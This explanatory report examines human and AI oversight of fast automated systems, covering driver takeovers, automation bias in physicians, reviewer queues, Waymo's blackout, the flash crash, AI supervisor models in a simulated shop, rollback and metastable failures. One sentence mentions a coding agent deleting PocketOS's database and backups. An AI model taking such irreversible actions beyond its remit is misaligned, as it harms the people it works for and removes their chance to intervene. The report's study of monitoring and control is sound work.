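Wang and Zhou measured the safety margin by time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision in the five seconds after disengagement was below the lowest in the five seconds before. Across takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation disengaged.

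A safety margin can shrink even when the driver responds well. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and gaining on it at 5 metres per second, so the time to collision is six seconds. If the driver takes one second to start slowing the car, the gap falls to 25 metres and the time to collision to five seconds. The driver then reduces the closing speed by 2 metres per second every second. After one second of slowing, the time to collision has risen to seven seconds, although the gap has shrunk further, to 21 metres.

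More generally, if s is the gap, c the closing speed and b the rate at which the driver reduces c, then

rate of change of time to collision = −1 + (s × b)/c²

The time to collision therefore begins to increase as soon as b exceeds c²/s. In the example, this threshold is 1 metre per second squared when the driver starts to slow down. If the driver brakes more gently, the time to collision keeps falling for a while.

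Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the 2,031 conflicts were resolved within about 2.1 seconds and three-quarters within five. They count a conflict as resolved when, for at least a second, the time to collision has returned to its earlier level or the car has stopped getting closer to the vehicle ahead. The estimate assumes that conflicts they couldn't follow to the end, for instance because the car's sensors lost the vehicle ahead, would have ended much like the others.

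Some cases were much more serious. Wang and Zhou separately reviewed 749 takeovers that they had selected for signs of danger. In 323 of these, the vehicle was rapidly closing on another one ahead. In 40% of those 323 cases, the time to collision fell below two seconds after the takeover.

Taking over may not have caused the loss of margin. If a car is closing on another at a steady speed, its time to collision falls until someone brakes hard enough, so the lowest value will often come after the takeover whoever is in control. Drivers also tend to intervene when the approach already looks bad. Wang and Zhou compared the cars' behaviour with a model of how people brake. The faster a car was closing on the vehicle ahead, relative to the gap and to the model's prediction, the more likely the automation was to disengage in the next quarter of a second.

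The clips cannot show how the same approach would have ended under continued automation, which would be the fair comparison. In about 30% of the rapid-closing cases, the recorded signals missed or misrepresented a vehicle that was plainly visible on video. If the automation had the same faulty information, leaving it in control might have ended in a crash. The clips do show that the danger can continue after a driver's first input. Wang and Zhou suggest that collision-avoidance systems should keep assessing the situation while the driver's braking takes effect.

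### Shared and traded steering

One way to avoid a late takeover is to keep the driver involved throughout. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of dividing the steering between a driver and an automated system. Under shared control, both applied force to the steering wheel at the same time, so the driver could feel and correct what the automation was doing. Under traded control, the automation steered alone until the driver pushed the wheel hard enough, then handed over steering completely. It gradually resumed steering once the driver had stopped pushing for more than a second.

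Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets drove along a simulated country road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower vehicles while others approached in the opposite lane. At some point in every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect the motorcycle, and only the driver could prevent a collision.

Under shared control, drivers reacted sooner (by 1.33 standard deviations), used less peak force (by 0.57) and kept a longer minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist (by 0.35). The smoothness of the car's path did not differ significantly between the two modes.

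The difference in reaction time may be partly due to how it was measured. Under shared control, George and colleagues counted a reaction when the driver's force began to conflict with the automation's, but under traded control they counted it when the driver gained authority over the steering. Time to collision does not have this problem and also favours shared control, though the effect is smaller. The study gives more direct evidence for shared control than the aircraft experiments, which did not compare it with traded control.

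Drivers also tended to report a greater sense of control when they shared the steering, and several disliked having to readjust after an abrupt takeover in the traded mode. But after allowing for the steering mode, George and colleagues found that drivers gave higher ratings for control in trials where they had reacted later, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. This may be because a late reaction requires a larger correction, which makes the driver's influence more noticeable.

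Drivers' impressions of the automation were unreliable too. They felt that the car understood them better when its steering force conflicted less with theirs, even though it was following a prerecorded path and could not respond to their intentions. Asking people how much control they feel they have is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what they do when the automation fails.

The participants were 23 to 36 years old, came from a university community and had been told that the automation might make mistakes. George and colleagues regard their results as preliminary evidence for an evaluation method, and they deliberately kept both steering modes simple. A traded system that warned the driver before giving up control might do considerably better.

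### Overruling advice in judgement tasks

A doctor who receives a diagnosis from an AI system usually has more than a few seconds to respond, but the difficulty is recognising when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, defines automation bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, this bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt.

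The problem predates current AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule incorrect computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a more recent experiment that shows how much experience helps. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

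| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. However, the experimenters made up the suggestions, so the percentages cannot be used to predict how radiologists would do with a real product that made different or fewer errors.

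Physicians may not learn from accumulating evidence that an AI is wrong. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI wrongly classified patients as more or less sensitive to a fictitious treatment. The treatment worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and not at all in the second. Physicians did not use the results they saw to overrule the classification, and in the second experiment they did not realise that the treatment was useless.

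*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, that tested whether physicians would notice an AI getting worse. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) mentioned the deterioration without prompting, and only 37.5% reported it when asked directly.

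Neely writes that the physicians did not reliably override the AI in the final stage, but does not report how often they did. The accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. If 0% reliability means that every suggestion was wrong, every correct answer meant overruling the AI, and the physicians did so successfully in about 58% of cases. In the other 42%, they either accepted a wrong suggestion or replaced it with a different wrong answer. Many of them were therefore rejecting individual suggestions without concluding that the system had failed.

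Some of the physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is often proposed for reducing automation bias because it gives people something to compare the advice with. It did not improve performance in the trial. In the final stage, the physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. A physician who judges first and then disagrees with the AI still has to decide which of them is wrong.

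It is too early to conclude that cognitive forcing never works, because the trial covered a single diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. But most of the physicians missed the problem, even though the sudden failure should have made it easier to notice.

Neely recommends that organisations that rely on human reviewers insert known errors into the reviewers' work, measure how many they catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer to a person. The trial's researchers favour monitoring by the organisation as a whole, because a fault may be visible across thousands of decisions even when no single reviewer has seen enough cases to suspect it.

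## Why does faster decision-making leave less room for intervention?

Physicians usually have time to think about an AI's diagnosis, but a driver closing on another car does not. For an intervention to work, a person has to finish four steps before the recovery deadline, the last moment at which some available action can still bring the system back to a safe state:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time left until the recovery deadline

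When automation takes people out of the loop, they need longer to notice and understand what is happening, while a faster system may leave them less time to do so. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act physically, adds that an early mistake in a long task may become visible only after there are fewer ways to recover from it.

### Deriving the deadline

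Suppose that a deviation x grows at rate a when nobody corrects it, and that the strongest available correction reduces it by U per second. With that correction fully applied,

rate of change of x = a × x − U

1. As in the earlier example of an operator with a limited correction, the deviation shrinks only if a × x is smaller than U, so x must be below U/a.
2. Until someone acts, a deviation that starts at x0 grows to x0 × e^(at) after t seconds.
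3. The deadline comes when x0 × e^(at) = U/a.
4. Solving for t gives the time left: (1/a) × ln(U/(a × x0)).

With U = 1 and x0 = 0.2, two growth rates give very different results. The last column uses 2.72 seconds, the average time drivers took to resume control in the studies described earlier.

| Growth rate a | Limit U/a | Time left | Deviation after 2.72 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per second | 2 | 4.6 seconds | 0.78 |
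| 1 per second | 1 | 1.6 seconds | 3.0 |

An average driver would have almost two seconds to spare at the slower rate, but at the faster rate the driver's first input would come more than a second after the deadline. Doubling the growth rate cuts the time left before the deadline by nearly two-thirds, because the deviation grows faster and the limit is also lower. These figures are only illustrative, since a real car's drift may not grow this way and its limits depend on the road and traffic.

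Doubling the strength of the correction, U, adds only ln(2)/a to the time left, or 0.7 seconds at the faster rate. Noticing the deviation when it is half as large adds the same amount. Someone who needed 2.72 seconds could recover only if the correction were about three times as strong.

Recovery also takes much longer when a person acts just before the deadline. At the slower rate, a person who applies the full correction after 2.72 seconds removes the deviation in about one more second. A person who starts after 4.5 seconds needs almost six more seconds, and any further disturbance in that time could push the deviation over the limit.

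The deadline for intervening depends on how fast the consequences build up, so a system that decides quickly does not always have an early deadline. The tank's controller could adjust the steam valve a hundred times a second, and the tank would still take minutes to overheat. Fast decisions are more dangerous when each one takes effect at once, as with payments, deletions and market orders. When the coding agent deleted PocketOS's database and backups, the deadline for saving them was the moment the deletion ran.

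### How many actions people can review

People may also run out of time because there are too many decisions, even if each one allows several minutes. Suppose a group of AI agents carries out 1,000 actions an hour and sends 100 of them to people for review. At three minutes each, the reviews take 300 minutes of work an hour, so five people must review without a break.

In practice, five reviewers are too few, because requests arrive unevenly and reviewers cannot make up the time they lose in quiet moments. If requests arrive at random and reviews vary widely in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 1.8 minutes with six reviewers and half a minute with seven. This wait is added to the time the review takes.

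A surge in requests delays reviews even after it ends. Suppose six people can complete 120 reviews an hour and normally receive 100 requests an hour. If requests double to 200 an hour for half an hour, 40 are still waiting when the surge ends. The reviewers can then reduce the backlog by only 20 an hour, so they need another two hours to clear it.

If the agents speed up to 10,000 actions an hour and still refer one in ten, the organisation needs at least 50 reviewers to keep each review at three minutes. If it keeps five reviewers, each review can last only 18 seconds. It could instead refer one action in a hundred, which would allow five reviewers three minutes for each, but no person would see the other 9,900 actions each hour.

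Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, explain why even a low error rate can make an irreversible loss likely at such volumes. If each action has an independent probability p of causing such a loss, the chance of at least one in N actions is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in 10,000, the chance is about 10% for 1,000 actions and 63% for 10,000. The calculation is weak because it assumes independence. Agents that run the same software may all meet the same difficulty at once, which produces long quiet periods and then more requests than a normal staff can answer.

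### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

That happened to the robotaxi company Waymo on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it should proceed. The staff advise the car but do not drive it (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

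According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed the answers and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over.

SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a March 2026 public hearing, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. People had to retrieve at least 63 by hand. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo had described a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The Voice of San Francisco, a local news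 site, counts almost 1,600 stoppages, which may include some cars more than once.

The stops counted in that figure lasted at least two minutes, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo's phone line for emergency services was also overloaded, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

Waymo (2026) says it usually has about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If 1,500 requests had arrived together and each had taken a minute to answer, 70 people would have needed 21 minutes to answer them all. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual delay, because the companies have not released the data they would need. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo and six other companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often their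 staff intervene.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. That seems right for any single car, since requesting help at a confusing junction is sensible. However, many cars requested help at the same time and waited in the road. Stopping is a safe fallback at the roadside, but a car stopped in the road can block a fire engine.

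Waymo's remedies include extra staff for major incidents, a system for ranking urgent problems, and software that alerts the cars to regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The software change reduces the reviewers' workload by leaving more decisions to the cars. Its safety depends on how well the cars handle such junctions without human advice. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but Waymo has not published how many of them involved such advice.

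### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets can reach a recovery deadline before anyone has noticed a problem. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, written jointly by the CFTC (the US futures regulator) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, is the main official account of that day's trading. That afternoon, a mutual fund group used an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program set its pace by recent trading volume, regardless of price. As other traders bought and resold the contracts, volume rose and the program sold faster.

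The price of the futures fell by more than 5% between 2:41 and 2:45:27 pm. At the end of the fall, it dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, according to testimony to a US Senate committee by Duffy (2010), the chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange. That drop set off an automatic safeguard at the exchange, which stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

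Many individual shares were still falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% above or below their earlier level. Most prices had returned to normal by about 3:00, and that evening the exchanges agreed to cancel those trades. People who had sold at 59% below the earlier price did not meet the cut-off and were left with their losses.

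### Slowing the system down

One remedy is to make the automated system act less often. If the agents carry out 500 actions an hour instead of 1,000, reviewers have half as many to check. This suits tasks that can wait, such as refunds, where a customer loses little if the money arrives an hour later.

Slowing the controller does not suit a process that keeps moving by itself. If the physics of the process makes a deviation grow at rate *a*, a slower controller leaves *a* unchanged and delays each correction. Stopping altogether can be worse. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop may be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with something. The robot may have to put the load down before it stops, and its designers have to work out such a sequence for each task.

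Slower operation also costs money. Shu and Wei argue that organisations under competition will try to reduce both human review and delay, so limits that protect human authority tend to weaken. Their model is theoretical and they do not measure this pressure, but a trading firm, for example, has an obvious reason to avoid being slower than its competitors.

### Automatic guards with limits that people set

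The five-second pause is an example of another approach, in which people decide beforehand when a machine must intervene. The main advantage of such an automatic guard is that it can wait longer than a person before acting. In the faster example above, where the limit is 1, a guard that reacts in a tenth of a second can let the deviation reach 0.9. A person who needs 2.72 seconds must react to anything above 0.066, about one-fourteenth of that size. Many deviations that small may be harmless fluctuations, so the person would face far more false alarms.

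*Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026), a conceptual paper on AI agents, holds that when systems outpace oversight, "rules written in advance cannot govern outcomes". The flash crash is a counterexample, because the exchange had written the rule for the pause in advance and it took effect within a fraction of a second. The claim is more convincing for situations that rule-makers did not foresee.

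The effect of the pause is less certain. CME Group (2010), which was judging its own safeguard, says the pause led to the rally by letting traders enter, change and cancel orders. The regulators found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during those five seconds. The timing fits CME Group's explanation, but this was a single event, and nobody can observe what the price would have done without the pause.

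A five-second pause in trading is long enough for trading programs to adjust their orders but hardly long enough for a person to find out why prices are falling. An advisory committee to the regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

A safeguard in one place can also move the problem elsewhere. The New York Stock Exchange slowed its trading in several falling shares, but according to CME Group, orders then went to other trading venues with possibly fewer buyers. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded for one cent each, more than two minutes after futures trading had resumed. A pause covering every venue would have avoided this, but it would also have stopped trading on venues where nothing was wrong.

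Finally, a safeguard may not work as its makers believe. All seven robotaxi and self-driving truck companies told Senator Edward Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. Markey's office (2026) replied that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this. A safeguard meant to correct human mistakes needs to be tested with deliberate mistakes.

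### Delayed execution

A system can also decide at full speed but hold each action briefly before carrying it out. If the agents that take 1,000 actions an hour hold each one for three minutes, about 50 are waiting at any moment, and a person can cancel any of them. This suits emails, refunds and deletions, which can usually wait a few minutes, but not steering, because delay makes a control loop less stable.

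The designer has to decide whether an action that nobody reviews in time should proceed or wait for approval. After the half-hour surge described above, with 40 requests waiting and six reviewers, the last request would wait about 20 minutes, so an action set to proceed after a three-minute hold would do so long before anyone saw it. If actions have to wait for approval, a surge brings the work to a halt, as it did with Waymo's cars. Letting unreviewed actions proceed seems reasonable where people can easily undo them, and holding them seems reasonable where waiting does little harm, but neither default is safe for an action that is both urgent and irreversible.

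Shu and Wei would not let AI systems make any decision that is very hard to reverse unless a person authorised it. This would keep reviewers' attention on the actions that matter most. There would still have to be enough reviewers, and Shu and Wei's proof that such limits preserve human authority does not cover urgent requests waiting in a queue.

### AI supervisors

If people are too slow to review every action, another AI model might do it for them. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested this in October 2026 with a simulated back office for an online shop, where AI agents issued refunds, cancelled orders, adjusted stock and sent emails. They recorded 62 agent runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success.

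A supervising model then watched each run without knowing how it would end. Before each irreversible action, it could let the agent proceed or replace the action, but it could intervene only once per run. To score an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to the moment before the action, replaced the action and let the agent finish the task, repeating this five times. The score was the success rate of these attempts minus the success rate when the agent repeated its original action from the same point, so the supervisor got no credit for recoveries that would have happened anyway.

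| Supervisor | Gain on failing runs (percentage points) | Interventions in the 25 succeeding runs | Average output per check (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 2 | 5,906 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | 3 | 8,660 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 1 | 1,732 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 8 | 1,766 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 3 | 1,008 |

The supervisors intervened in nearly all the failing runs and substantially improved the agents' chances of success, though many of the runs still failed. Their unnecessary interventions did almost no harm. In most of these, the supervisor issued a refund or sent an email in the agent's place, and the agent still completed the task. Unnecessary interventions might be harmful in settings where the supervisor's action could itself be a serious mistake.

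An intervention can spoil work that might have succeeded. In a separate test, models looked for the decisive mistake after a run had failed. In one run, the only fault was a missing or incomplete email to the customer. When the agent repeated its last refund, of €2.66, and continued, it succeeded in three of five attempts. When Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the refund to €12.26, all five attempts failed.

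A model's skill at explaining failures also did not reliably predict its skill at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised success by 45.2 points when it could study the whole failed run, but by only 30.6 when it supervised the same runs live. When supervising live, it tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document or an order, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The other three models that Canale and Soulis tested in both roles showed no clear difference between the two.

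An AI supervisor also needs time to respond. The two best supervisors wrote the most at each check, and generating 8,660 tokens at 100 tokens a second would take about 87 seconds. The simulated shop was paused until they responded, but a falling market would keep falling. The study therefore supports AI supervision of office work more than of fast physical or financial processes, and even for office work it covers only one simulation with mostly small, error-prone agents.

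Failures would probably be much rarer in ordinary use than in these recordings, where 71% of runs failed. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs are heading for failure, and that a supervisor catches all of them but also intervenes in 12% of the others, which was DeepSeek's rate in this small sample. The supervisor would interrupt 114 good runs to catch 50 bad ones. A person who spent three minutes checking each of the 164 interventions would need more than eight hours.

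## Why can rolling back a connected system make it less stable?

Canale and Soulis could return their simulated shop to the moment before a refund because everything the shop dealt with was part of the simulation. Rolling back a real shop would not change the records held by its warehouses, banks and suppliers. Reconciling those records with the shop's own can overload the systems involved. The danger is greatest when systems are tightly coupled, meaning that a change in one quickly forces changes in others.

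### The price of being able to go back

Keeping a rollback available costs something even on a single computer. Saving a checkpoint takes time, and the computer often has to pause its other work. Saving less often reduces this cost, but a failure then destroys more work. Cappello, Casanova and Robert (2009), in *Checkpointing vs. Migration for Post-Petascale Machines*, write the share of time lost as

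C/T + T/(2M)

where C is the time it takes to save a checkpoint, T the interval between checkpoints and M the mean time between failures. The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work lost to failures, since a failure comes once every M on average and destroys half an interval's work.

A longer interval T reduces C/T and increases T/(2M), and their sum is lowest when the two are equal. This gives T = √(2CM), which J. W. Young published in 1974 and engineers call Young's approximation. The smallest possible loss is √(2C/M). If saving takes one minute and a failure occurs every 24 hours, the best interval is about 54 minutes.

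| Interval between checkpoints | Lost to saving | Lost to failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10.00% | 0.35% | 10.35% |
| 54 minutes | 1.85% | 1.88% | 3.73% |
| 4 hours | 0.42% | 8.33% | 8.75% |

The formula leaves out restart time. Cappello and colleagues add it as a separate term, which does not change the best interval. A half-hour restart once a day would add another 2.1%.

Jobs that run on more machines lose more time to failures. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) explains that if a job needs N identical machines at once, the time between failures is that of a single machine divided by N. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a field report on training a language model with 504 graphics processors (GPUs), found a failure every 56 hours on average. Each save took 18 to 32 seconds, and saving and lost work together took up 1.8% to 3.2% of the time. Loading the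 data after a restart took 33 minutes on average, which at that failure rate would take up about another 1%.

Lablup also cites Meta's training of a model on up to 16,384 GPUs, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours. At that rate, training would lose at least 10% of its time to one-minute saves and another 18% to 33-minute restarts. Restarts can also take longer on larger clusters. According to *FFTrainer* (2025), re-establishing communication among 2,048 GPUs can take 1,000 seconds.

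Young's approximation assumes that someone notices a failure at once. A person who discovers a mistake a day later needs a checkpoint from before the mistake, so the organisation has to keep old checkpoints. On Lablup's cluster, stored data grew from 450 to 963 terabytes in 55 days, mainly because checkpoints accumulated.

### Spare machines and old versions

A rollback also needs working machines to run on. Lablup's cluster kept three of its 63 machines, or 4.8%, as spares, a larger share of its capacity than it lost to checkpoints and failures. Spares still ran short because operators often reserved them to keep unreliable machines out of the main job. Larger clusters may need proportionally fewer spares. Cappello and colleagues calculated that 16,384 machines that each fail about once a week would need only 16 spares if each failure tied up a machine for just a few minutes.

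Companies that run websites can go further and keep a complete second copy of the system. They install new software on the idle copy, switch the traffic to it, and switch back if something goes wrong. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing over the internet, says this kind of rollback is nearly instantaneous but doubles infrastructure costs while both copies run.

The old version must also still work with the rest of the system. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives the example of servers that exchange a regular signal, called a heartbeat, and close a connection after five seconds without one. Suppose a new version sends heartbeats only every ten seconds. While both versions are running, the old servers close their connections to the new ones. This happens during both deployment and rollback, so neither is safe.

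Engineers can make such a change safe by splitting it into two releases. The first would make every server wait 25 seconds before closing a connection, and the second would lengthen the interval between heartbeats to ten seconds. Engineers could then undo the second release at any time, but they would have to undo it everywhere before undoing the first. They need to take similar care with databases. AWS Community, a site for developers, warns that the previous version of an application stops working once someone deletes the database fields it uses. Engineers therefore have to keep those fields for as long as anyone might want to roll back.

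### The domino effect

When systems exchange messages, rolling one back can force others back too. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues give the basic rule in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*: if a sender returns to a point before it sent a message, the receiver must return to a point before the message arrived. Otherwise the receiver's records would include a message that, according to the sender's records, was never sent. If only the receiver goes back, the sender does not have to follow, because the message counts as still on its way, although the network may have to deliver it again.

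Suppose a plant has three systems that each save a checkpoint every half hour, but at different times.

- Purchasing saves at 10 and 40 minutes past the hour. Five minutes after each save, it tells the stock system which deliveries to expect.
- Stock saves on the hour and half hour. Five minutes later, it tells production which materials are available.
- Production saves at 20 and 50 minutes past. Five minutes later, it tells purchasing what to buy.

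Purchasing fails at 10:48 and returns to its latest checkpoint.

| System | Returns to | Message it has now not sent | System that must go back next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | 10:40 | 10:45, to stock | Stock |
| Stock | 10:30 | 10:35, to production | Production |
| Production | 10:20 | 10:25, to purchasing | Purchasing |
| Purchasing | 10:10 | 10:15, to stock | Stock |
| Stock | 10:00 | 10:05, to production | Production |
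| Production | 9:50 | 9:55, to purchasing | Purchasing |

The pattern, which computer scientists call the domino effect, repeats until all three systems are back at the start of the day. If they started at 8:00, each has lost more than two and a half hours of work to a single failure, although none had gone more than half an hour without saving.

Coordinated checkpoints prevent it. In the simplest method that Elnozahy and colleagues describe, one program acts as coordinator.

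1. The coordinator asks every system to take a checkpoint.
2. Each system stops work, lets messages already on their way arrive, saves a tentative checkpoint and reports back.
3. Once all have reported, the coordinator tells them to make the new checkpoints permanent and discard the old ones.

When connected systems save their checkpoints together, every message in a receiver's checkpoint also appears in the sender's. If the three systems had saved together at 10:30, each would have lost 18 minutes of work in the failure at 10:48.

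The drawback is that every system has to stop while the slowest one saves. Other methods avoid the pause by sending a marker ahead of the first message after each checkpoint. The marker makes the receiver save before it processes that message. Coordination also delays any output that leaves the group. A supplier will not roll back with the plant, so the purchasing system should not send an order until a joint checkpoint includes it. With a checkpoint every half hour, the order could wait for most of that time unless the systems took an extra checkpoint.

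Another solution is to log every incoming message and replay the log after a failure, so that each system repeats what it did before and the messages it sent remain valid. This works well after a power cut but is less useful to someone who wants to undo a bad decision, because the replay would repeat it. If purchasing decides differently the second time, stock and production will already have acted on messages that no longer apply.

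### Failures that outlast their cause

Sometimes a system does not recover even after engineers undo the change that made it fail. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern "metastable failure" in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic or a faulty update, overloads the system, and the system's own response keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone.

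Retries are the most common cause. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Customers' software resends any request that has gone unanswered for four steps. The server processes requests in order of arrival and does not recognise duplicates.

With these figures, the tipping point is a backlog of 140 requests. A backlog of that size takes four steps to clear, so a request that joins a longer queue will be resent before its answer arrives. Suppose demand jumps to 65 requests per step.

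- If the surge lasts three steps, it leaves a backlog of 90. No request waits long enough to be resent, and the server clears the backlog in 18 steps.
- If the surge lasts six steps, the backlog reaches 180, and a new request waits more than five steps. Soon the server is receiving each request twice, or 60 messages per step, although customers are again making only 30 requests. The backlog grows by 25 per step. Once the wait exceeds eight steps, customers' software sends every request three times.

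The overload therefore continues after the surge ends. Before the surge, the server handled 30 requests per step without difficulty. With two copies of every request, the backlog would shrink only if demand fell below 17.5 requests per step, and with three copies, only if it fell below 12.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that such failures arise from how components interact, not simply from overload. In their account, components that are each stabilising on their own destabilise one another in combination, much as two stable controllers can when control alternates between them too quickly. Resending unanswered requests and working through a queue in order are both sensible, but together they keep the server busy with duplicates. They prefer to process original requests before retries. The server can then answer all 30 new requests in each step, so none needs resending, and use its spare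 capacity for the old ones. Making customers' software wait longer after each failed attempt also works, but it delays some answers.

Their account also covers failures without the usual signs of overload, such as one on a large commercial gaming platform where the number of active servers kept rising and falling.

Operators often accept the risk of metastable failure because it lets them serve more customers with the same equipment. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests per second. If a cache (a store of recent answers) handles 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 per second. But if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. A rollback that restarts the cache could have the same effect, because the cache would start empty.

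Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, most of them from public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and in over 55% engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by dropping requests. During an AWS outage in April 2011, engineers reversed the network change that had triggered it, but they also had to shed load and add capacity, and the outage lasted almost 67 hours. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade were metastable. The exact counts are uncertain because many reports lacked detail and the researchers had to judge whether each failure had sustained itself.

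### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, made its losses worse by removing new software. The main account of the case is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the US securities regulator.

Knight was preparing its order-routing system for a new trading programme that began on 1 August 2012. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the part that counted completed trades, so Power Peg would no longer stop buying or selling once an order was filled. When installing the new code, a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

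When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 per second. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. At one point, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it worked. But flagged orders were still arriving, and the old code on those servers now responded to them as it had on the eighth server. The SEC found that this "worsened the problem", though it did not estimate by how much.

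The rollback restored an earlier version of the software, but not the conditions that had made it safe. In 2003 the flag had a different meaning and Power Peg still stopped when it should. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the trades whatever their cause, but it would also have delayed legitimate orders. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

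### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

After Amazon's engineers correctly repaired a fault, the recovery work overloaded another system. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the automation that maintains internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database service that many others depend on. Three copies of a program apply successive versions of the address list. Late on 19 October 2025, one copy was running far behind. It had checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied that list, another copy had installed a much newer one. The old list replaced the new one, which was in effect an accidental rollback. The other copy's clean-up routine then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left DynamoDB without any address.

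Other systems lost contact with the DynamoDB database at 11:48 pm, and engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 am. Meanwhile, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had been losing its leases, the temporary registrations it uses to track those servers. Without a lease, a physical server could not accept new virtual servers, which customers rent. When DynamoDB returned, the management system tried to renew the leases across its whole fleet. The attempts took so long that they timed out before finishing, and the system queued them again, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

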